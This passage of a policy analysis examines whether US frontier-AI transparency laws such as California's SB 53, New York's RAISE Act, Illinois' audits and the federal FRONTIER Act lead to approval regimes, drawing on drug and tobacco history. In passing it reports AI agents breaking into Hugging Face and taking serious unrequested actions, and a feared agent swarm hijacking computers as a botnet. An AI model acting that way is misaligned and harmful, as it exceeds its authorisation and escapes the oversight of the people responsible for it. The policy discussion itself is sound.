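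Little remains of it beyond what City & State New York describes as a duty to give a warning in the safety plan. The amended text published by the New York State Senate requires a developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The state can enforce a promise never to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk only if the developer's framework includes one.

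Cooley lists an audit requirement among the provisions that the governor's rewrite dropped, but the text that the legislature passed does not contain one. MultiState places the requirement in the bill as introduced, so legislators seem to have removed it before passing the bill.

Bores said the outcome proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" but "merely a first step". New York's act goes slightly further than California's but falls far short of the bill New York's legislature had passed six months earlier. The amended act does contain one provision that fits the stepping-stone forecast. From January 2028, the new office must report every year on incidents and recommend any changes to the act. The office can also add reporting and publication duties on its own, but the text does not appear to let it restore the ban.

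### Illinois adds audits

In July 2026, Illinois went a step beyond the disclosure laws already enacted by requiring audited disclosure. TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them, Dougherty reported. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, supported the bill.

Scott Wisor of the group Secure AI, who had helped shape the Illinois measure, was already proposing a next step. He wanted outside evaluators to judge a model's risks as well as compliance, and to say when the model was ready for release. If a later law made their judgment binding, Illinois would have something close to an approval regime.

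Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs staff, by contrast, told an Illinois Senate committee that the three states could create a "de facto national direction of travel", though the company still preferred federal rules. Lawmakers estimated that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market. A company that must comply with all three has good reason to want their rules aligned, which makes it harder for any one state to go further than the others.

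### The federal bills

Congress first considered blocking state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike that proposal, a ten-year moratorium, from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Since then, the main proposals have paired limits on state laws with federal duties for developers.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, attributes the change in mood largely to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities were unprecedented. Administration officials who had dismissed the security risks of AI began to take them seriously. In early June President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Because companies can decline, the reviews do not amount to approval, but they could leave the government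 with staff experienced in examining models.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks much like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that licensed outside organisations would have audited them. In exchange, states could not have regulated the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the bill would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

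Critics attacked the exchange more than the federal duties. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said the draft would turn what is now a minimum for state laws into "a federal ceiling". House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework on frontier safety so far, but he judged it "net-negative as written" because it displaced so much state law.

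Any bill that starts with audits also faces a practical objection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a federal blueprint from OpenAI and found that the duties it listed would have to be introduced in sequence, because its audits, severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports all relied on methods that "do not yet exist". This supports starting with disclosure, but only if someone develops the methods in the meantime, and a law that requires only publication does not fund that work.

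Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with a company's size. All frontier developers would report incidents and publish a report with each model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI over three years would also need a framework and an annual audit. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which SB 53 does not have.

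The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the very largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. The verifiers would apply a test set out in the Act, under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk with the precautions in place. A verifier would report at least every six months. It could lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to be unsafe, but it would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

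Verifiers could not block a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A suspension could last 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one, and could be renewed only on a fresh finding. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, calls this a unique provision. This power creates a limited approval regime, in which models may go ahead unless an official steps in.

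The extent of this limit depends on how the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk, which it describes as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm, so a literal reading would cover a present chance of disaster even if no attack was on the way. A court would probably give the word "imminent" more weight than that.

The invented company Tarnfield illustrates what the power might add. If it had spent, say, $1.5 billion on AI over three years, it would have to tell the Commerce Department about catastrophic risks from its models, including models in internal use. An official who learned that novices could complete four of six laboratory stages could order a suspension. Provisional and final orders together could last 135 days, much longer than the four weeks Tarnfield's testers wanted. Officials could therefore use the company's disclosures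 to decide when to exercise a stronger power, whereas SB 53's confidential filings have no such use.

It is unclear whether the bill can pass. OpenAI backed parts of it in September, its first support for a federal mandate on outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

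That month, Senate negotiators were considering a stricter draft bill that would have given developers a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). John Thune, the Republican majority leader, told reporters that guardrails on frontier models made sense to him, while Trump saw no role for Congress (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). The talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

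Five days before that report, two Democrats and two Republicans announced a milder bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The order of events resembles California's in 2024 and 2025, when a disclosure bill went forward after a stricter one had failed. Legislators seem able to agree on disclosure, which helps disclosure laws pass but does not bring an approval regime any closer.

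On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Its evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Even so, the draft went further than the scheme Anthropic had proposed fifteen months earlier, in which companies certified their own compliance and nobody could block a model.

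| Measure | Place in the range of options | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Disclosure only | Yields to federal preemption | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Substantive standard | None | Replaced before it took effect |
| RAISE Act as amended | Disclosure, with a rule-making office | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Audited disclosure | None | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
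| Great American AI Act | Audited disclosure | Three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Audited disclosure; a substantive test for the largest developers; temporary power to block | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Introduced July 2026; referred to House committees |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Substantive standard and power to block | Overrides state AI laws | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
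| Senate disclosure bill | Disclosure, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission | Unclear from the first reports | Announced September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluation; blocking only through a court | Overrides some state laws | Not introduced when it leaked |

The enacted laws have become slightly stricter. Legislators' proposals have become much stricter, but the strictest have failed or stalled.

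### Preemption as a brake

Federal preemption matters more than anything else to the forecast that transparency laws will be a ceiling, because it can stop states from going further even if their voters want more. Its effect depends on what Congress replaces the state laws with. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from adding to it, Illinois would lose its audits and New York's office could not add reporting duties. Only Congress could then respond to a new danger.

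The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower. It prohibits new state obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risk, but preserves laws of general application, such as the one under which California is suing OpenAI. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the three states' frontier laws, although the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether it covers existing duties. A state ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models does not clearly fall under any of the three subjects. The clause could therefore block mild state rules while allowing strict ones, unless a court found that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme.

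Another clause would make it harder to expand federal regulation. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. That makes sense if only ever larger models are dangerous. If smaller models became dangerous, as Newsom feared when he vetoed SB 1047, Congress would have to pass another law.

The federal government can also slow the states without a new statute. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, recounts that Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement of the state's algorithmic discrimination law on the day the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit. The court blocked the law three days later, and by June legislators had advanced a narrower replacement. Trump's December 2025 order also called for federal documents clarifying which state laws were at risk, but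 Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments* notes that the agencies had not issued them. Without that guidance, a cautious legislature may decide to wait.

### Drugs, from labels to approval

American drug law is the best example of a disclosure rule that grew into an approval regime, a change that took 56 years. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned false labels and made manufacturers state how much alcohol, morphine, cocaine and certain other substances a medicine contained. It did not require testing before sale. In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that the ban on false labels covered only claims about a medicine's contents, not claims about what it could cure. Congress then prohibited false claims of a cure, but the government had to prove that the seller intended to defraud.

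Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent years losing cases under these rules, and in 1933 they supported a bill to replace them. They assembled an exhibit of products they could not act against under the law, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. Reporters called the exhibit the Chamber of Horrors. Four years later, Congress still had not passed the bill.

In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had not tested it for safety, and it killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied alcohol, although it contained none. If the label had said "solution", the sale would have been legal. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic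 Act in June 1938. The act required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and let them start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected.

The next step also followed a disaster, this time mostly abroad. The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had repeatedly found the manufacturer's evidence inadequate and kept the drug off the market. When the story reached newspapers in July 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, which had grown out of hearings on prices and which his colleagues had weakened. Congress strengthened the bill and passed it in October. From then on, the FDA had to approve a new drug before sale, and companies had to prove that it worked, not just that it was safe.

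In both cases a disaster led Congress to act, but the earlier law had already produced an agency with trained staff and a long record of cases that the old rules could not reach. By 1962 it had also given a reviewer the power to delay a drug. Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the agency's strength came largely from the reputation it had built. Supporters of the stepping-stone forecast have this gradual growth in capacity in mind. The same history shows how long the first step can last without a public disaster. The 1906 law stayed largely unchanged for three decades, and better evidence alone did not move Congress.

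Opponents of approval regimes can cite the same history. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) calculated that the 1962 rules had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half. Later researchers found other causes for part of the decline, but few doubt that approval delayed some useful medicines. If AI law followed the same path, opponents would be right to count such delays among the harms of the initial transparency law.

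### Cigarettes and the cost of a warning

Cigarette regulation fits the ceiling forecast much better. After the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health, the Federal Trade Commission planned to require warnings on packs and in advertisements. Congress instead required the weaker label that the companies preferred, and it barred both the Commission and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements until July 1969.

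That expiry date makes the case a useful comparison for the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act draft. As the date approached, federal regulators prepared tougher rules, including a ban on broadcast advertising. Congress had to act again, and in 1970 it passed a law that strengthened the label and banned cigarette commercials on television and radio from January 1971. The law also made preemption permanent and widened it to bar states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. An end date can therefore force Congress to revisit a freeze, but it also gives companies another chance to bargain over the terms.

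The label then protected the companies in ways its supporters had probably not foreseen. In 1992 the Supreme Court decided in *Cipollone v. Liggett* that the federal warning barred some claims by smokers that advertisements should have told them more. In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes under its existing powers. The Court stopped it in 2000, by five votes to four, partly because it took Congress's separate tobacco laws, including the warning laws, as evidence that Congress did not want stronger regulation by the agency.

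Congress did not require product review until the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, 44 years after the first warning law, when smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. New tobacco products now need the FDA's permission, but cigarettes already on the market in February 2007 could stay there. No single disaster prompted the change. The new evidence that most influenced it came from internal documents that the companies had hidden and that the labelling law had never required them to disclose. Leaks and lawsuits made these documents public in the 1990s.

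### Supplements, where disclosure stayed

Dietary supplements such as vitamins and herbal pills have never needed approval. When the FDA moved to tighten its rules in the early 1990s, manufacturers and their customers campaigned against the change, and Congress responded with the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994. Companies may sell a supplement without proving that it is safe or that it works. If they claim a benefit, the label must say that the FDA has not evaluated the claim. The government has to show that a product is dangerous before removing it.

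The 1994 law faced a serious test over ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold for weight loss that was linked to heart attacks and strokes. One manufacturer, Metabolife, had collected about 14,000 customer complaints while assuring the FDA that it knew of no serious problems. In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher who had been taking ephedra, died of heatstroke. The FDA banned ephedra the next year, a decade after the law passed. In 2006 Congress made companies report serious harm to the agency, but it did not require approval before sale.

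Preemption does not explain this outcome. The supplement industry had grown from a few thousand products to tens of thousands, and millions of customers liked having easy access to them. The 1994 law had also put the burden of proof on the government, a burden agencies rarely meet quickly. Frontier AI has more than a billion users and far more money behind it. Its users might resist an approval regime even more strongly than supplement buyers did, unless a disaster turned them against AI companies.

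### How much three histories can prove

Three cases are too few to settle whether transparency laws lead to approval regimes, especially when all three are familiar, come from the same country and mostly involve the same agency. Choosing cases because they ended in approval also creates a bias. Suppose legislatures had passed 100 disclosure laws and five had led to approval regimes. Someone who looked only at those five regimes would find a disclosure law behind each one and might conclude that disclosure leads to approval, even though it did so only 5 percent of the time. Several real disclosure laws, including the ones on toxic emissions and restaurant hygiene, have never led to approval regimes.

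Including securities law would change the tally further. The Securities Act of 1933 required disclosure rather than having federal officials judge whether a share was a sound investment. Later laws added audits and stricter oversight of auditors, but the federal government still does not judge the merits of a share. Some states did, but in 1996 Congress barred them from doing so for nationally traded securities. Few people consider the lack of federal merit review a failure, because investors can use the disclosed information to protect their own money. This history suggests that disclosure rules can become much stricter without turning into an approval regime.

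The histories are more useful as evidence of how transparency laws lead to approval regimes, or fail to. Drug law moved forward because there was already an agency with staff and grievances, and a bill already drafted, when disaster struck. Cigarette law stalled because Congress preempted other authorities without putting a capable regulator in their place. By that comparison, SB 53 is a weak step toward an approval regime, since its reports go to an emergency office with no power to write rules. New York's office looks more like the early FDA. The FRONTIER Act would create the strongest agency of the three, and would stop the states from experimenting in the same areas.

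Warnings, rather than disasters or mandated disclosures, have driven most of the movement in AI regulation so far. Bullock credits a company's announcement about a model's abilities, and Newsom's office cited incidents that had mostly become public outside SB 53. If politicians keep responding to warnings, AI law could move faster than drug law did. But they may do no more than make proposals, as Congress has so far.

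### Signs that would separate the forecasts

| What to watch | If disclosure is a stepping stone | If disclosure is a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Federal preemption | Congress leaves states free to go further, or replaces their laws with an agency that can tighten the rules | Congress bars state additions and requires little beyond disclosure |
| State reports on incidents, from January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York | New bills use details found only in these reports | Legislators rarely mention them |
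| Staff | Offices hire people who can test models, and ask for more powers | A few officials file documents |
| Illinois audits | They start on time, and legislators then ask auditors to judge safety | Legislators delay them or narrow them |
| The next serious incident | Binding limits follow | Only wider reporting duties follow |

Preemption is the easiest of these five signs to observe and probably the most informative, because it would limit the other four. Staffing takes longer to show results but may eventually matter as much. The response to an incident could be misleading, since a severe enough disaster might lead to approval regimes even without earlier disclosure requirements.

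In October 2026 ARI, a critic of the transparency-first approach that wants minimum standards, proposed a framework requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal could be groundwork for limits on that practice, or a sign that even strong critics now ask for what they think can pass.

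California will offer an early test if its legislature takes up Newsom's proposals for safety standards and emergency shutdown powers in 2027. Passing them would fit the stepping-stone forecast but would not prove that SB 53 was the cause, because the break-ins of 2026 alarmed people everywhere. If states without disclosure laws adopted binding limits just as quickly after the same incidents, disclosure laws would have made little difference. If only California, New York and Illinois did so, disclosure would look more like a cause, although those three states were already the most willing to regulate.

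## How long disclosure can remain enough

Anthropic supported all three state transparency laws, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that such laws were no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he maintained that transparency had been the right policy in 2024 and 2025 but called for "more serious and binding regulation", including a government power to block dangerous models. Most critics of SB 53 think disclosure was too weak from the start. Amodei thinks it was right for a time, so he needs a way to tell when it stops being enough.

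### Why Amodei changed his position

In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape human control, but it did not know what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. Amodei feared that a law written then would burden companies with pointless duties and miss the real risks. He says Anthropic had seen this happen under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. When a company sets its safety requirements in advance, items that hardly matter can take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are left out. A statute is also harder to change than a company policy, so he wanted the law to require disclosure first.

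He also gives a political reason, which is that measures such as transparency "felt like all that was possible" while most officials still saw AI as another consumer product. Legislators were right to wait if the obstacle was ignorance about the risks, but if it was official indifference, binding rules may already have been justified in 2024 and had no chance of passing.

By June 2026 Amodei thought both obstacles had shrunk. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, the company's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Amodei expected biological risks to follow soon. He also thought AI might amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. The Mythos findings support binding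 rules on cybersecurity much better than rules on biological weapons, for which Amodei offered a forecast.

### The powers in Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It deals with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

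Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, along with a safety framework and system cards. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports, have access to the most capable models, and publish a review. The evaluator could publicly disagree with the company about how dangerous its models are. To stop companies from picking lenient evaluators, agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the top-rated ones to companies.

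A government agency could then act if it found one of four violations:

- the company had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company's assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

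It could seek fines, stop the company from deploying further models until it corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

Amodei compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the FAA puts the burden of proof on the aircraft maker, which has to show that a design meets the safety standard before airlines can carry passengers in it. Under the fourth violation, somebody has to find that a model is dangerous. In its October review of Anthropic, for example, METR was far from satisfied with the company's evidence, but its best guess was that the risk was low, so the review would probably not have given an agency grounds to act.

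The framework also differs in timing, because it requires regular evaluations but not one before each release. If the invented company Tarnfield were covered, it could still release its model on the Monday, and the evaluator might not read the testers' memo until months later. The agency could then restrict the model, but customers would already have been using it.

Anthropic also proposed limits on the agency, to prevent officials from favouring one company or punishing another. One option would let the agency act only through a lawsuit, except for temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent. Another would forbid it to rely on its own assessment of risk, so that it could act only on the four listed violations. The agency would also have to treat models of equal ability alike, and companies could quickly challenge its decisions in court. The ban on using its own risk assessments has the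 most serious drawback. If the agency's experts found a danger that the company and its evaluator had both missed, they would have to persuade the evaluator before the agency could act.

The framework's definition of a reportable incident drops California's condition that someone must be hurt before a company has to report stolen weights, but it keeps California's clause on deception almost word for word. A month later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and California officials decided that the deception clause did not require a report.

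### The autumn proposals

By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development as well as test the resulting systems. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI systems had become much better at helping to build their successors since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown agents taking serious actions nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

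On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or deployed one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access". A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and further rules would moderate how fast the whole industry advances. The government could block internal training as well as releases, through a defined administrative process.

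The speed limit might be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants a law that makes every company wait, because a company that waited 90 days alone might lose its lead, but he considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

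| Date | Outside check Anthropic or Amodei proposed | Government power over models |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | None; companies certify their own compliance | None |
| June 2026 | Independent evaluators review risk reports | Fines and limits on deployment after a listed violation |
| Confidential bill, published by Politico in October 2026 | Evaluators, who need no licence | Blocking only if a court accepts that a catastrophe is imminent |
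| November 2026 | Testing by agencies or licensed organisations, and evaluators inside companies | Blocking of releases and internal training |

The October bill is the exception. The June framework also included requiring a lawsuit as an option, but it would have let the agency act on a "significant" risk, whereas the bill required an imminent one. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, while Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". What Anthropic's lobbyists will accept is probably better evidence of the company's position than what its chief executive recommends in an essay, although the company did promise to rewrite the clause on state laws.

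### Evidence from an interested party

Almost all the evidence in the June essay came from Anthropic. Mythos was its model, the data on AI helping to build AI came from its institute, and the story about badly chosen requirements concerned its policy. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) calls the essay's argument sturdy and its narrative self-interested. In the blog post *When Power Writes the Rules*, deepbitcheesebrew accepts that the essay is substantial but asks what follows when the person raising the alarm is also building the most powerful systems.

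Anthropic's position is easily attributed to commercial motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* noted that the company had filed a draft for its stock market listing that same month. Investors may well like to hear that a company's products have strategic importance. After the November essay, David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, repeated his charge of regulatory capture. He said big developers could absorb the "fixed costs", but the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

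The June thresholds answer part of Sacks's objection, because a business that adapts a small model would fall far below them. The evidence varies in quality. Outsiders can check a reported software flaw by trying to exploit it, no matter who found it. The Hugging Face attack involved a competitor's models and came to light through its victim. By September, then, Amodei no longer depended only on Anthropic's word that current models can do serious harm.

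Amodei's claims about timing are harder to check because a few companies hold the best data on how fast AI is speeding up its own development and whether a destructive swarm is 6 months away or 60. Those companies disagree less than one might expect. On the same day as Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. But a legislator can't confirm Amodei's forecast by asking another company that might gain from the same rules.

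### The case for staying with disclosure

John Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that detailed rules cannot keep up with AI. His argument applies to Amodei's tests as much as to earlier proposals. Anthropic's framework suggests that an agency could keep its guidance current through rulemaking.

From the beginning, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) described SB 53 as part of a sequence. Their Carnegie article, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* likewise summarised California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building up the evidence. Neither gives a date for the next step. Dean Ball's draft federal law comes closer to one. In *Be It Enacted*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he asked politicians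 to combine disclosure rules with restraint "for only a few years". That is too long if Amodei is right about his 6 to 12 months, but a sensible period for study if the danger is a decade away.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives a reason to expect disclosure to remain enough for longer. It accepts that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argues that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. A hospital, for example, may need years to reorganise its work around a model that could already read its scans. The paper also describes a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

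This is a good argument about jobs and productivity, but a weaker one about catastrophic misuse. An attacker does not need institutions such as hospitals to reorganise, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any organisation adopting anything. Breaking into a computer is also a task with a checkable result. The argument applies better to attacks with many uncertain practical steps, such as producing and spreading a pathogen. Besides relying on slow effects, Kapoor and colleagues want institutional reform, and they call society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected defence.

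Others favor a middle course. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the Obernolte–Trahan bill, says that disclosure alone leaves companies to evaluate themselves. It proposes an independent "crash test" of the models, with government deciding how much risk is acceptable. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, criticize leaders for swinging between industry self-regulation and strict approval before release, and want Congress to find another path.

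### Whether testers and regulators are ready

The power to block unsafe models is useful only if someone can tell which models are unsafe. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", and suggests that policymakers could start with lighter powers and revisit them as evaluators improve.

OpenAI's federal blueprint, also from June, would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, to evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. American drug law had a similar default before 1962. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the evaluation requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. Making developers wait until the agency has finished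 would keep the public safer when the agency is slow, but developers would bear every delay, including delays to harmless models.

A government evaluator may need only a manageable number of staff. The institute counts roughly five frontier companies and thinks a government evaluator could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. If each company released six models a year and each evaluation took a team four weeks, the 30 evaluations would need 120 team-weeks, which three teams of ten could provide. The government would have to compete for those 30 specialists with the companies they would be testing, and the specialists would still lack reliable tests for some of the dangers.

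The FAA had a much better start. Mark and Scher (2025) recount in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress created it after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, but the federal government had been certifying aircraft designs since 1927. Even with that experience, the FAA made serious mistakes. It let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of that plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI agency that relied on developers' staff for its expertise would risk the same problem.

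Mark and Scher think approval rules would probably survive a constitutional challenge. They expect courts to find that model weights aren't protected speech, and they think a licensing system with proper procedural safeguards could be lawful even if the First Amendment did apply. But Congress would have to authorize the rules explicitly, and the required procedures for agency rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

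The federal government has blocked models without any such statute. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the public market, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The center argues that this made the government's new reviews of frontier models "voluntary" in name only. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) found it hard to see a coherent strategy behind these measures. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the country needs a transparent and lawful way to do what the administration had improvised.

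This weakens the case for leaving blocking powers out of the law. An executive branch that believes a model is dangerous may use whatever powers it has, without publishing criteria or treating developers equally. ARI complains from the other side that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. That seems slightly too strong, since Anthropic's fourth violation and the FRONTIER Act's test for the largest developers both come close to requiring it.

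### A small decision model

The arguments so far concern several different quantities, and some simple arithmetic shows how they interact. All the numbers here are invented, and the units are arbitrary. Let:

- p be the chance that the danger is real;
- L be the loss if it strikes;
- C be the cost of strict rules that turn out to be needless;
- h be the chance that harm comes during the disclosure period, if the danger is real;
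- q be the chance that disclosure leads to adequate law in time, if harm has not already come.

If legislators adopt strict rules now, they waste C if the danger is not real, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If they start with disclosure, society escapes a real danger only if no harm comes early and adequate law follows, which has probability (1 − h)q. The expected cost is therefore pL[1 − (1 − h)q].

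Take p = 0.1, L = 1000 and C = 80. Strict rules now cost 0.9 × 80 = 72. The cost of disclosure first depends on h and q:

| | Legislature responds well (q = 0.8) | Legislature responds badly (q = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm unlikely in the disclosure period (h = 0.05) | 24 | 71.5 |
| Harm fairly likely in the disclosure period (h = 0.3) | 44 | 79 |

With these numbers, disclosure first is better in three of the four cases, though in one of them by only half a unit. Strict rules are better when the danger arrives quickly and the legislature responds badly. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.2, strict rules cost 64, while the four costs of disclosure double to 48, 143, 88 and 158, so strict rules become better in three of the four cases. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one thinks the danger is twice as likely as the other does.

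Among other simplifications, the model assumes that strict rules work perfectly, whether they come now or later. If they prevented only 80 percent of the loss, then in the bottom right-hand case strict rules would cost 92 and disclosure first would cost 83, making disclosure first the better choice. Early rules are worth adopting in the bottom right-hand case only if they prevent at least 91 percent of the loss. The model also assumes that a legislature can pass strict rules immediately, but eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen had no new laws to report. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed.

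Some of the model's omissions favour one side. Disclosure might make companies more careful, which would strengthen the case for starting with it, or lead to needlessly strict rules, as its opponents fear, which would weaken that case. The model also assumes that strict rules cost nothing when the danger is real. It treats a disaster as a single event, although a smaller accident might prompt legislators to act in time, as accidents did in drug law. Some people would reject the method itself because they do not think an irreversible loss belongs in the same sum as compliance costs.

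### Which numbers the two sides dispute

Amodei's change of position amounts to a higher p after Mythos and a higher h after the Hugging Face attack. He has put q low throughout, since he does not expect Congress to keep pace. Those who would start with disclosure think q is higher, and many of them think C is large because a regulator would write bad rules. Amodei gives them some support when he complains that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to pass through regulation and calls for that process to be reformed. He distinguishes AI from the products it helps to create, but an opponent can reply that drug regulators did not set out to be slow either. In the bottom right-hand case, C would only have to rise from 80 to 88 for disclosure to become the better choice.

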